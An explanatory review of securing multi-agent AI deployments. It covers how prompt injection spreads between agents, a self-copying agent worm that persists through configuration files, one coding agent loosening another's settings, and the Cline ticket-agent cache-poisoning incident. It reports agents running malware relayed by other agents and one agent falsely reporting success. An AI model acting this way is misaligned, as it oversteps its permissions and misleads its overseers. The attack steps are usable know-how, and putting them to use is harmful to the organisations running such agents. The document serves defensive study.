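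The classifier is also the part an attacker could most easily mislead. Noyan acknowledges that it would grant too many permissions if someone poisoned the task description, and the evaluation contained only legitimate tasks. Delegation makes poisoning more likely, because a sub-agent's task description may come from an agent that an attacker has already misled. Attenuation would limit the harm, since a misled classifier still couldn't grant more than the delegating agent holds.

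Noyan also measured what the prohibition layer would do if an attacker bypassed the classifier. The layer reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and not at all in the other three. It also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in the departments where it helped. Almost all of those tasks would have used only one permission from the forbidden pair, but the agent's role gave it both. Checking which permissions an agent actually uses would avoid most of these errors, but Noyan hasn't tested that version.

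### Withdrawing permission while a task is running

A helper with its own credential can keep running after the triage agent that launched it has stopped, and queued work can still run after both have stopped. Suppose the helper has queued a suspicious build that will write to the cache. An administrator then cancels the task, revokes the triage agent's token and sees its process end. The build can still run because the build service had already accepted it.

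Zhu and Wang (2026) use an example in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* to show that a cancellation message, a revoked token or an ended process doesn't prove that the work has stopped. A cancellation message shows only that a service accepted or attempted the request. MCP and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, both treat cancellation as a request for cooperation. Revoking a token may not affect credentials derived from it, and ending a process doesn't stop work it has already sent elsewhere.

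Zhu and Wang's solution has three parts. The permission system stops issuing anything new under the old permission. Each service installs a *fence*, which checks actions as they take effect and rejects any that depend on that permission. A coordinator then accounts for work still in transit between services. If evidence is missing, the coordinator reports the result as indeterminate, and it never treats a timeout as success.

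In a small simulated test with no outside provider, a late action succeeded in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that withdrew the permission without a fence. It was blocked in two runs that used both withdrawal and a fence, and the fence still worked after a restart. Zhu and Wang note that their method can't confirm a shutdown at a service that offers no way to check or block pending work.

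Stopping every helper would be simpler, but it can interrupt legitimate work, such as a build for another engineer whose permission is still valid. *VERA* (2026) therefore argues that a revocation should specify the link between two agents, and an agent with another valid link should continue. Zhu and Wang add that the work must first switch explicitly to the other permission. Otherwise, the helper could finish the suspicious build under the second engineer's authority.

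*Agent-ZTA* (2026) examines whether a system should immediately restrict a helper agent whose credential is still valid when the agent that delegated to it is no longer trustworthy. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and automatically invalidate tokens across the whole delegation chain after suspicious behaviour. That is quicker than waiting for an administrator, but a false alarm would stop every agent that depends on the chain.

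No form of revocation undoes completed actions. The AOS design requires a record of the actions that finished before the revocation took effect, and it requires escalation to a person if revocation takes longer than a declared limit. For the example company, that record would have to include any release that had already used the build.

### Is least privilege enough?

The principle of *least privilege* is to give each program only the access it needs for its job. Muruaga points out that an agent with no way to send messages can't send out documents, whatever instructions it receives. But a useful agent needs some permissions, and it can misuse those.

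For example, in another of Ji and colleagues' smart-home tests, the owner asks an agent to give their daughter access to the house, using her ID from a recent message. An attacker's text in the message substitutes a different ID. The agent calls the correct tool on the owner's behalf but gives access to the wrong person. This attack worked against CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted text. A narrower permission would have helped only if it had named the daughter's ID, which the owner had asked the agent to find. A rule against acting on unfiltered messages would block the attack, but it would also stop the agent from giving the daughter access.

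Muruaga's system, the *Agentic Principal Chain*, adds a check that each action fits a task declared at the start. Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into each run, so that the results wouldn't depend on whether a model resists manipulation. The check reduced successful destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0% and successful manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The system as a whole lowered completion of ordinary tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. By design, it doesn't judge whether an action that fits both the permissions and the task is the right one.

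Permissions that are reasonable separately can also be harmful together. An agent that may read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication as a property of everything an agent has access to, so checking each call separately won't detect it. Muruaga's system remembers what an agent has done during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. With this check, the rate of data theft in AgentDojo fell to zero in all four task areas, from between 75% and 100%.

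The guarantee behind that result holds only if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the system decides on requests one at a time. If it checked two requests simultaneously, each could pass because neither check would take the other request into account.

Muruaga's system doesn't cover combinations that span separate sessions, such as the triage agent's influence on releases through the build cache. Neither agent delegates to the other, so attenuation never applies. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that permission reviews need to cover an agent's influence over other agents. After such a review, the example company might let the release agent use only cache files from builds that customers' tickets can't influence.

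## How does an attack on one system reach another?

At the example company, a stranger could reach the release agent through a file that the triage agent put in the build cache. At least five kinds of shared resource can carry an attack from one system to another.

| Route | What the first system writes | What the second system relies on | Why differing autonomy matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | A request or a report | That a request from another agent is legitimate work | An agent that needs no approval acts before anyone has read the message |
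| Shared memory | A note for later use | That the note is true | A developer sees the edit an assistant proposes, but not the note behind it |
| Shared configuration | Settings or standing instructions | That its owner chose them | An unsupervised agent can change what a supervised one may do without asking |
| Shared tools | A tool, its description or a recommendation to install it | That the tool does what its description says | An unattended agent may install or call a tool that a person would have questioned |
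| Build caches | A file for later builds to reuse | That a legitimate build produced the file | A release process can publish the result with no review |

Researchers have tested single agents much more than groups. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies that attacked agents and published their materials, and most of the evidence came from agents working alone. The success rates for attacks spreading between agents therefore come from a fairly small number of experiments.

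### Requests from another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that refuses a malicious instruction from a person will carry it out when another agent passes it on. The researchers used 18 models, in versions dated November 2024 to July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each attack, they tried to make an agent install malware on a test computer.

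In the first of three set-ups, the user typed the instruction. In the second, the agent retrieved a document containing the instruction in invisible text while answering an ordinary question. The third used a similar document but two agents. One could read documents but not run commands, so it passed the instruction to the other, whose only job was to carry out what it received.

| Source of the instruction | Models that ran the malware at least once |
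|---|---|
| The user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A poisoned document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

These percentages are the share of models classed as vulnerable. Each model faced six versions of the malicious prompt, with up to three runs of each, and a single success was enough to class it as vulnerable, so 100% doesn't mean that the attack always works. It is still a strong result, because one of the six versions worked on every model when it came through another agent, while the most effective version placed in a document worked on 78% of models.

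Llama 4 had refused to run the malware when the command came from the user or the document, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 had refused when it came from the document. All three ran it when another agent asked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but the models may instead have been reacting to how the command was presented. In the document, it came with urgent demands and orders to ignore what the model knew. The second agent received only the command, and its role was to execute commands. A model might refuse the document's version because the wording looks manipulative and run the bare command because nothing looks odd. If so, training models to be more suspicious of other agents may not help much.

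Narrower tools did help in one case. The researchers gave three of the models a tool that could only test a network connection. The user and document attacks still worked, but the attack through another agent failed because the second agent took only the network address from the message. That attack succeeded again on all three models when they had a file-search tool that can also start other programs. A company that restricts an agent to "safe" tools therefore has to check everything those tools can do.

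### Do newer models refuse more often?

The closest test on more recent models is one of the attacks in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to chat services. In a shared chat, a compromised agent asked another to copy a block of instructions into its own configuration. The researchers counted the attack as successful only if the second agent saved the instructions, acted on them after a restart and passed them on.

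This worked in 96% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3.2, 39% with both GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Super, and 31% with Kimi K2.5. Some recent models therefore refuse another agent most of the time. But all five gave in at least once, so 100% of them would again count as vulnerable by the criterion of Lupinacci and colleagues. Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. Across all the attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, Kimi's failure rate rose from 22% on the first attempt to 40% after up to three.

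Newer commercial models have done well in related tests that don't involve a second agent. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes 50 new prompts that falsely claimed authority, each tried ten times on 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The attack success rate was 0% for twelve of the models. According to the paper, these rates depend on how the prompts were placed in the conversation and don't measure vulnerability to attacks in general.

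The wording of a malicious instruction also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks compromised GPT-5.2 on 132 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 119 of them. In legal work, however, Opus was much easier to mislead when the malicious instruction looked like an ordinary workflow step. Requests between agents usually look like workflow steps, so a model that resists crude attacks may still follow a malicious request from another agent.

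Models differ in how well they resist hidden instructions, which is a particular problem in a mixed deployment because departments may choose different models. *AgentAudit* (2026) scored models out of 100 on a task with hidden instructions in email. Claude Sonnet 5 scored above 90, while GPT-5 scored 30, the maximum after a critical failure. If the weaker model reads the email and sends the stronger one a request that looks normal, the stronger model's resistance to suspicious email offers little protection.

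An agent may also accept a request without elaborate deception. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people other than the owners asked agents to do things. The agents complied with most requests and disclosed 124 email records, refusing only what looked openly suspicious. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents cast in a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests from a higher-status agent. This suggests that a sub-agent may be easier to mislead through its orchestrator than an orchestrator through its sub-agent.

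An orchestrator can also trust the agents below it too readily. In one run reported in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator gave a disk-cleaning job to an agent that was labeled as a frontier model but ran on a less capable one. The agent ran a poisoned script and reported success, and the orchestrator accepted the report without asking any other agent to check.

Not every injected message spreads. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports an attempt to extract a secret from agents in a group chat, which mostly failed. One agent revealed the secret, but the other two didn't repeat it. In a separate system with a coordinating agent, a prompt that had failed in all five trials succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. The samples are very small, but the results are consistent with the AgentWorm result on repeated attempts.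 An agent that runs all night gives an attacker many more chances than an assistant whose user would notice a strange request being repeated.

#### Signed messages

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 43% for attacks through tool output. These figures are probably high for current systems, because the models date from 2024 and, for each attack, they reported the result for the most vulnerable of three models.

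They then added a cryptographic signature to every message and a record of the agents that had contributed to it. The success rate of attacks sent through messages fell to 2.8%. They explain that injected instructions can't forge a signature. This is true of messages from outsiders, but an agent that an attacker has misled can sign its own malicious request in the normal way. To stop that request, the receiving system would have to check the record of contributors and refuse work that began with untrusted text, much as SEAgent does with its labelled paths.

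### Shared memory and shared tools

A message usually has an immediate effect, but a saved note can remain harmless for weeks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document found during a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session later. One study in the survey planted false records using only ordinary queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate measures how often the records entered memory, not how often an agent would later act on them.

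Suppose the example company let its triage agent and editing assistant share notes on past bugs. A stranger's ticket leads the triage agent to save a note that a security check is obsolete. A month later, a developer asks the editing assistant to tidy up the file containing the check, and it proposes deleting the check. The developer sees a plausible edit from a trusted assistant, with no sign that the idea came from that ticket. Approval would work better if the screen also showed where the information behind the edit came from.

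A tool can pass instructions to an agent before the agent uses it. Agents read tool descriptions to decide which tools to call, and Chu notes that a malicious server can hide instructions in those descriptions. This attack worked 42% of the time in Paul and Nandy's experiments.

Many agents can also install *skills*, packages of instructions and code that add an ability. Zhang and colleagues had a compromised OpenClaw agent recommend a malicious skill to others in a shared chat. This was their most effective attack, with a success rate of 82%, compared with 55% for a direct request and 51% for a link to a web page. Even on Kimi K2.5, the most resistant model, it worked in 53% of trials. Installing a skill normally involves following set-up instructions, so an instruction to change the agent's configuration seems less out of place there than in a chat message. OpenClaw's skill marketplace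 scanned packages for malware automatically but didn't require anyone to review the code.

### Settings that another agent can change

Developers often run two coding agents on the same files, for instance to have one review the other's work. Each agent keeps its settings in files, which may list the commands it can run without asking. Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could make an agent loosen its own settings. Some vendors responded by requiring the user's permission before an agent changed those settings.

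In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red, 2025), Rehberger showed that this protection covered only the agent's own settings. Hidden instructions could make GitHub Copilot change the configuration of Claude Code in the same workspace. The next time the developer used Claude Code, it loaded the changed configuration and could then run the attacker's code. It could also loosen Copilot's settings in return. Willison (2025) notes that sensibly designed agents already prevented changes to their own settings, but running several different agents together made this kind of attack possible again.

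The two agents don't have to exchange messages, and the attacker's text never has to reach the second. A developer who sets Claude Code to ask before each command could therefore lose that protection because of a different product. Having checked Claude Code's settings once, the developer might have no reason to check them again.

Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft's security team didn't consider it severe enough to fix immediately, though it might look into better mitigations. That judgement is easier to understand for one developer at one computer than for a company where an unattended agent writes to files that many people's assistants load. Embrace The Red recommends preventing agents from accessing each other's configuration, and asking the user before an agent writes to any hidden settings file, which only works if a user is there to answer.

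OpenClaw still had the same weakness in 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of 393 surveyed community templates for OpenClaw's personality file protected the core configuration from changes requested by other agents.

### Prompts that spread by themselves

Two 2024 studies showed that a prompt could copy itself from one AI system to another. The Morris II worm spread through poisoned emails that AI email assistants retrieved and sent on. Lee and Tiwari demonstrated malicious prompts that replicate across connected agents, and Paul and Nandy compare these prompts to computer viruses. Zhang and colleagues point out that Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant and stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email.

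AgentWorm gave the attacker lasting control of infected agents. After one message, an agent wrote the attacker's instructions into the configuration it loads at every start. It then followed them after each restart and passed them to every new agent it met. All 90 tracked infections survived five restarts, and no agent removed one on its own. The experiments used unmodified OpenClaw software on an isolated network.

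How far the worm travelled depended on the route. The experiment stopped each chain at five hops. Chains that used a skill averaged 4.8 hops and those that used a web page 4.1, because every agent received an identical copy. Chains that relied on agents repeating the text averaged 3.0. Each model reworded the instructions slightly, and they became vaguer and less authoritative along the way.

An agent can also pass on an attack that doesn't harm it. Agents running Kimi K2.5 often saved the malicious instructions but refused to run the command in them, and some still sent the instructions to other agents. An administrator who looked only for malicious commands would miss these agents. In a mixed deployment, a closely supervised assistant could spread an attack in the same way if its user rejects the harmful command but the assistant leaves the instructions in a shared file, where an unsupervised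 agent finds them.

To estimate the spread through a large population, Zhang and colleagues multiply the number of contacts per round, *k*, by the success rate, *p*. With five contacts and Kimi's 40%, each infected agent initially infects

*k* × *p* = 5 × 0.40 = 2

others per round. In their model, about 95% of agents end up infected if administrators clean 5% of the infected ones each round. The model assumes that everyone runs the same AI model and that laboratory success rates hold in the wild, so it is better read as a warning about direction than as a forecast. A firm with three agents has no use for an epidemic curve, but persistence and silent carriers can affect it just as much.

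Warnings in the agent's instructions were a weak defence. The most specific one reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely in the researchers' tests, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that none of 82 public configurations enabled it.

### The Cline incident

The example company's triage agent closely resembles a real one. In December 2025, Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, set up a Claude-based agent to read the tickets that people file on its GitHub page. Two first-hand accounts describe what followed. Cline published *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), and Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, published *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026).

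Any GitHub user could start the agent by filing a ticket, and the agent could run commands. Cline had sensibly limited the agent's other permissions. The agent could read the source code and write to tickets, but it couldn't change the code or access the credentials for publishing releases.

The weak point was a cache. GitHub's build service let every workflow on the project's main branch read and write the same cache, including workflows that never used it deliberately. Cline's nightly release process took software libraries from that cache, and it did hold publishing credentials. Willison (2026) explains that both workflows stored their libraries under the same name. The possible attack therefore had four steps:

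1. A stranger files a ticket whose title contains instructions.
2. The ticket agent follows them and runs the stranger's code.
3. That code replaces libraries in the cache with tampered ones.
4. The nightly release process loads the tampered libraries, which copy its publishing credentials.

The agent could therefore, in effect, publish Cline's software, although its own permissions didn't allow it. Separate credentials for nightly and final releases would not have contained the damage either, because two of the online stores tied credentials to the publisher rather than to a particular product. A nightly credential could also publish the main version.

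| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using the ticket agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Adnan Khan reports the flaw privately. He gets no substantive reply to this or to three later messages |
| 28 January | An unknown person files a ticket with instructions in its title |
| 9 February | Adnan Khan publishes his findings. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials, but deletes the wrong token for npm, a public software library |
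| 10–11 February | Adnan Khan forwards an anonymous claim that stolen credentials still work. Cline replies that it has revoked them all |
| 17 February | Somebody uses the remaining npm token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline replaces it about eight hours later |

The unauthorised version was identical to the previous one except that it also installed OpenClaw. It was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to a count by the security company StepSecurity reported in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed user data, and describes OpenClaw as a legitimate program that poses no security risk. That description seems too favourable, given how easily Zhang and colleagues compromised OpenClaw in its default configuration, though installing a program doesn't necessarily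 start it.

The flaw and the unauthorised release are well documented, but the link between them is less certain. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered the deleted ticket of 28 January from an archive and concludes that its author stole the token and was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. He believes this person copied the method from Adnan Khan's test project, which was public at the time. Khan also saw failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the result of a tampered cache. However, SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief got the token, and the AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" used this route.

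#### What changed when nobody was watching

Cline's ticket agent ran on Claude Code, but nobody was there to approve its actions. An unattended agent must either refuse actions that need approval or have permission in advance, which Cline had given. The same software can therefore have human approval as a safeguard on a developer's laptop but not on a build server. Rizwan concludes that letting an AI model run commands while it reads untrusted text amounts to letting every GitHub user run them.

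The approval step was missing, and the model didn't stop the attack either. Cline's ticket agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then only a month old. When Adnan Khan tested the attack on a copy of the project, the model followed the planted instructions every time. The instructions presented the extra action as a routine part of handling the ticket, and similar wording also made Opus 4.6 more vulnerable in the DTap tests.

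Cline has since removed the ticket agent, and says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. Its release workflows no longer use the cache, which slows builds somewhat but prevents a compromised agent from reaching them through it. These changes would not have prevented the release of 17 February, because by then the agent had been gone for eight days and the thief needed only the token. To address this, Cline has replaced its permanent npm tokens with proof of identity from the build service. It also now tests whether old credentials have stopped working. In February it relied on a management page that showed no active tokens while the stolen one still worked.

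## What does it take to isolate AI systems from one another?

Cline's repair removed one path between two systems, the shared build cache. Complete isolation is much stricter because it rules out every path, including those nobody has noticed. Computer scientists call this *noninterference*. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* trace the idea to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. System A doesn't interfere with system B if removing all of A's actions would leave everything B observes unchanged.

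### Perfect isolation and its limits

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the definition as a formula. A shared computer starts in state *s*₀ and carries out a sequence of actions α. Three functions describe what happens:

- run(*s*₀, α) is the state after those actions;
- output(*s*, *a*) is what a system gets back when it performs action *a* in state *s*; and
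- purge(α, *v*) is the sequence α without the actions of any system that must not affect system *v*.

System *v* is isolated if, for every sequence α and every action *a* that *v* can perform,

output(run(*s*₀, α), *a*) = output(run(*s*₀, purge(α, *v*)), *a*).

Suppose the example company's build cache holds a good copy of a component. The triage agent replaces it with an old copy, and then the release agent reads the component. The release agent gets the old copy on the left side of the formula, but the good copy on the right side, where purge has deleted the triage agent's write. The two sides differ, so the triage agent interferes with the release agent. If each agent had its own cache, the release agent would get the good copy on both sides.

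The condition applies in one direction at a time, so the triage agent could still read the release agent's cache, as long as reading it changed nothing the release agent could observe.

Writing to a file is only one way to interfere with another system. UT Austin's *Non-Interference*, another set of lecture slides, explains "interfere with" as having an effect visible to the other system, whether on a file or on some other attribute of the computer. If the triage agent fills the disk and the release agent's next save fails, the triage agent has interfered, although a list of file permissions wouldn't show it. Rushby makes a related criticism of security rules based on access control, since a system can satisfy them all and still be obviously insecure.

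A company could turn the formula into a test by starting the release agent twice from the same state, once with the triage agent's recorded actions and once without, and comparing what the release agent reads. Comparing what it then does would be less reliable, because an AI agent can act differently on identical input. A difference in what it reads proves interference, but a match proves little because the test covers only one sequence of actions and the definition covers all of them.

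To deal with all sequences at once, Rushby proves a version of Goguen and Meseguer's *unwinding theorem*. It guarantees isolation if three conditions hold:

- two states that look the same to *v* give the same output for each of *v*'s actions;
- two states that look the same to *v* still look the same after the same action in both; and
- an action by a system that must not affect *v* leaves *v*'s view unchanged.

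These conditions apply to the shared computer, so a team doesn't have to predict what an AI agent will decide. It has to show only that no action available to the agent can change the other system's view. That is still a lot of work for anything as complicated as a build service, and the proof covers only the effects in the team's model. If the model leaves out timing, for example, the proof does not rule out one system slowing another down.

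Most useful systems would fail the test anyway, because their owners want them to affect one another. The example company's release agent is supposed to wait when the triage agent marks a ticket urgent. Rushby describes a similar case, a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit, while the header, which the network needs to read, goes around it through a bypass. The plain-text side must therefore affect the network side, but only through the encryption unit and the bypass. Rushby calls this kind of rule *channel control*.

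The ordinary definition can't express it, because purge would either keep or delete all of the first system's actions. The improved version, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, takes into account what happens after each action. An action on the plain-text side may affect the network side only if the encryption unit or the bypass acts in between. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) applies the same approach to systems that run concurrently. Its method first identifies which systems may pass information to the observer over a given sequence of actions, then keeps only those systems' actions.

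For a mixed deployment, channel control is usually the more realistic goal. The company decides which effects it wants, sends each one through a component that checks it, and closes the other routes. The definition doesn't cover what that component should check, which Rushby treats as a separate problem.

### Layers outside the agent

Several ordinary measures can close routes between systems, and each covers different ones.

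| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processes | One program reading or changing another's working memory | Every file and login available to the user's account | Very little |
| Containers | Access to files and programs outside the container | Shared folders; flaws in the operating system that containers share | Setting up each container and its limits |
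| Small virtual machines | Most attacks through a shared operating system, since each machine has its own | Shared folders and services | More memory and slower starts |
| Settings outside the workspace | Changes to another agent's permissions or standing instructions | The work files that both agents need | A person has to make legitimate changes |
| Network allowlist | Connections to addresses that aren't on the list | Misuse of the addresses that are | Upkeep, and failed jobs when a task needs a new address |
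| Credentials held by a proxy | Theft of passwords and tokens | Misuse of the access while the agent is running | Another service that must stay available and well protected |
| Separate memory and model context | Text meant for one model influencing another | Whatever the systems exchange through files and messages | Repeated work and less shared knowledge |

A stronger container doesn't protect a resource that somebody has deliberately connected to it. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* that an agent inside a container can still use everything mounted there unless something checks its individual actions. If the example company put its triage and release agents in separate virtual machines but connected both to the same build cache, the tampered file would still reach customers.

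A new process normally inherits its parent's *environment variables*, named values where developers often keep passwords, so Hegelich and colleagues remove the sensitive ones first. They also limit each process's memory, processor time and file sizes. These limits help against accidents as well as attacks, because an agent that uses up a computer's memory can stop every other program running on it.

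Keeping settings outside the workspace would have blocked the attack in which one coding agent loosened another's permissions. But a file inside the workspace can be a *symbolic link*, which redirects elsewhere. Software therefore has to check where a path leads as it opens the file, because another program could change the link after an earlier check. Log files also belong outside the workspace. Hegelich and colleagues warn that an agent under an attacker's control could use readable logs as a map of the company's paths, rules and credentials. In their system, monitoring software can read a short header for each event, but the details are encrypted with a key the agents don't have. The drawback is that investigators need that key in an emergency.

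A network allowlist has a similar gap between checking an address and connecting to it. Software may look up a permitted name, find an acceptable public address, and look the name up again when it connects. If the second lookup returns a different address, the connection can go to a private service inside the company. Hegelich and colleagues prevent this by looking the name up once and connecting only to the address they checked. But an allowlist can't distinguish ordinary data from a stolen secret sent to a permitted site.

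With a credential proxy, the agent sends a request without a password, and a separate program adds the password after the request leaves the sandbox. If Cline's release process had worked this way, tampered libraries couldn't have copied the publishing credentials and used them a week later. They could still have sent the proxy a request to publish something while the process was running. The proxy therefore needs narrow rules about which requests it will carry out, or it becomes another confused deputy.

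Memory needs the same protection as any other shared resource. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary, with access controls and checks on what goes in and what comes out. Separate stores for each agent are simpler to secure, but several may hold the same customer's data, and the company has to delete it from each one. Wibowo and Polyzos note that *vector databases*, which find records by similarity and often serve as agents' memory, at first only mark a record as deleted, and removing it takes a resource-intensive clean-up.

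Private working copies of code, which developers use to coordinate agents, partly isolate files but provide none of the other protections in the table.

### A hub between separate applications

The measures above control what an agent's program can reach, but several applications can also share one model inside an assistant. The assistant typically loads a description of every installed application into the model's context, along with the data each one returns, so text from one application can change how the model uses another.

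Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, built an assistant that gives every application its own process, memory and instance of the model. The applications can communicate only through a central *hub*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to email a report from a cloud drive:

1. The hub's planner, which is a language model, decides that the task needs the email application and may also need the drive application.
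2. The hub starts the email application and, with the user's permission, passes it the request and any data it needs.
3. The email application asks the hub for a way to retrieve a file. It doesn't learn which application will do this.
4. The hub supplies the format that the request must follow, and compares the request with its own plan.
5. The hub asks the user for permission, with a warning if the request isn't in the plan, and then passes the request to the drive application.
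6. The drive application's answer returns by the same route, again with the user's permission.

Ordinary software relays the messages, so instructions hidden in them can't change how it handles them. It also discards any message in the wrong format. Software can often check a date or a number, but Wu and colleagues found no reliable way to check free text for malicious instructions, so they leave that to the user. A user can give two applications lasting permission to work together, though the assistant still asks before an irreversible action such as sending an email.

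#### Security results

Wu and colleagues tested 1,598 attacks on GPT-4, taking 1,054 from the InjecAgent collection and adding 544 of their own. They compared IsolateGPT with an assistant that had the same features but no isolation.

| Aim of the attack | Succeeded without isolation | Reached a permission prompt in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Make another application do harm | 10–29% | 0–9% |
| Steal data from another application | 33–36% | 14–19% |
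| Steal data from the assistant's central memory | 2–6% | 0–5% |
| All attacks | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The two columns measure different things, because an attack that reached a prompt in IsolateGPT would succeed only if the user approved it. Every such prompt carried a warning, but the researchers didn't test whether people would pay attention to it. GPT-4 also refused many of the attacks by itself in both versions, so the figures don't show the effect of isolation alone. The rates for central memory are low mainly because of a flaw in the test, in which the attacks requested data under different names from the ones the memory used.

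In a mixed deployment, there may be nobody to answer the prompt. An unattended agent would then have to refuse every request that isn't in the hub's plan. Nobody knows how many legitimate jobs this would block, because Wu and colleagues approved all prompts automatically when they measured ordinary performance.

IsolateGPT also aims only to stop an attack from spreading between applications, so a malicious email can still mislead the email application. Ji and colleagues' tests with poisoned databases showed that the planner is another weak point.

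Isolation also prevented some accidents. Wu and colleagues installed a fiction-writing application that told the model to be imaginative and a medical one that told it to be factual. When a user reported fatigue and pain, the shared assistant mixed a story into the diagnosis, while IsolateGPT used only the medical application's instructions. In another test, a flight-booking application requested unspecified "personal information", and the shared assistant gave it details of the user's heart surgery. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission first, but when the user refused, the application didn't receive the details it needed for the booking, and the user had to type them in.

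#### Costs

Isolation didn't reduce task success, but it took more time and money. Both assistants gave correct final answers in all tests with one application or several independent ones, and in 95% of tests where applications had to work together.

| Type of request | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No application | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One application | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
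| Several independent applications | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several collaborating applications | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of requests. But 62 of the 103 requests used at most one application, and those involving several took about twice as long on average. A company whose systems regularly work together should expect the larger figure, at least without the optimisations the researchers suggest. In a small sample of requests, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run.

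### Rules that follow the data

Separating applications doesn't limit what each may do with information it has legitimately received. *Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and restricts what that data may trigger. CaMeL and FIDES apply this approach to AI agents.

According to Hegelich and colleagues, CaMeL takes the order of actions from the user's trusted request, so text the agent retrieves later can't redirect the program. It also attaches rules to data and checks them at each tool call. If the example company's triage agent worked this way, it might plan to read the ticket, classify it and set one label. The ticket's text could influence which label the agent chose, but couldn't add a step that writes to the build cache. An attacker can still do harm by changing a value within a permitted step, as in the smart-home attack that substituted another person's ID.

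Hegelich and colleagues built a more detailed set of labels into ActiveSecHarness, a 2026 security system for coding agents. Every agent session and file has two labels. One records trust, on a scale that runs from trusted through sanitised and derived to untrusted. The other records whether the data is public or sensitive. When an agent combines information from two sources, the result takes the worse label of each kind. With τ for trust and σ for sensitivity,

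(τ₁, σ₁) ⊔ (τ₂, σ₂) = (less trusted of τ₁ and τ₂, more sensitive of σ₁ and σ₂).

The labels then determine what the agent may do:

- After it reads untrusted public text, it may only inspect local files.
- With public information derived from such text, it may edit files in its workspace and run tests without network access, but not run arbitrary commands or connect to the network.
- After it reads anything sensitive, it may not run arbitrary commands or connect to the network, however trusted the source.

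Cleaning up the format of a text can improve its trust label, but a text that contains a secret must still be treated as confidential until software removes the secret or a person explicitly allows its release.

Labels also pass between agents. When an agent writes a file, the file takes on the agent's labels, and the next agent to read the file takes on the file's labels. If one agent reads a password and saves a disguised version in a notes file, a second agent that reads the notes can no longer connect to the network, even if it doesn't recognise the password.

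#### What the labels cost

Hegelich and colleagues compared three policies on 12 attacks and 12 legitimate jobs, each with five steps. A policy that judged every step separately stopped 8 of the attacks and none of the legitimate jobs. A simple lock, which blocked most actions once an agent had read anything from outside, stopped all 12 attacks but also 10 of the jobs, because ordinary programming work often starts with reading a bug report. The third policy, which combined detailed labels with checks on files and other resources, stopped every attack and allowed every job.

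Only half of this gap clearly supports the researchers' claim that security software needs to remember earlier steps. Of the four attacks that the step-by-step policy missed, one hid a harmful path inside an archive and another disguised a program as an ordinary file. A policy could catch both by inspecting the file, without remembering anything. The other two depended on earlier steps, including the attack through the notes file. With only 12 cases of each kind, the results are also compatible with a true success rate against attacks as low as 74%.

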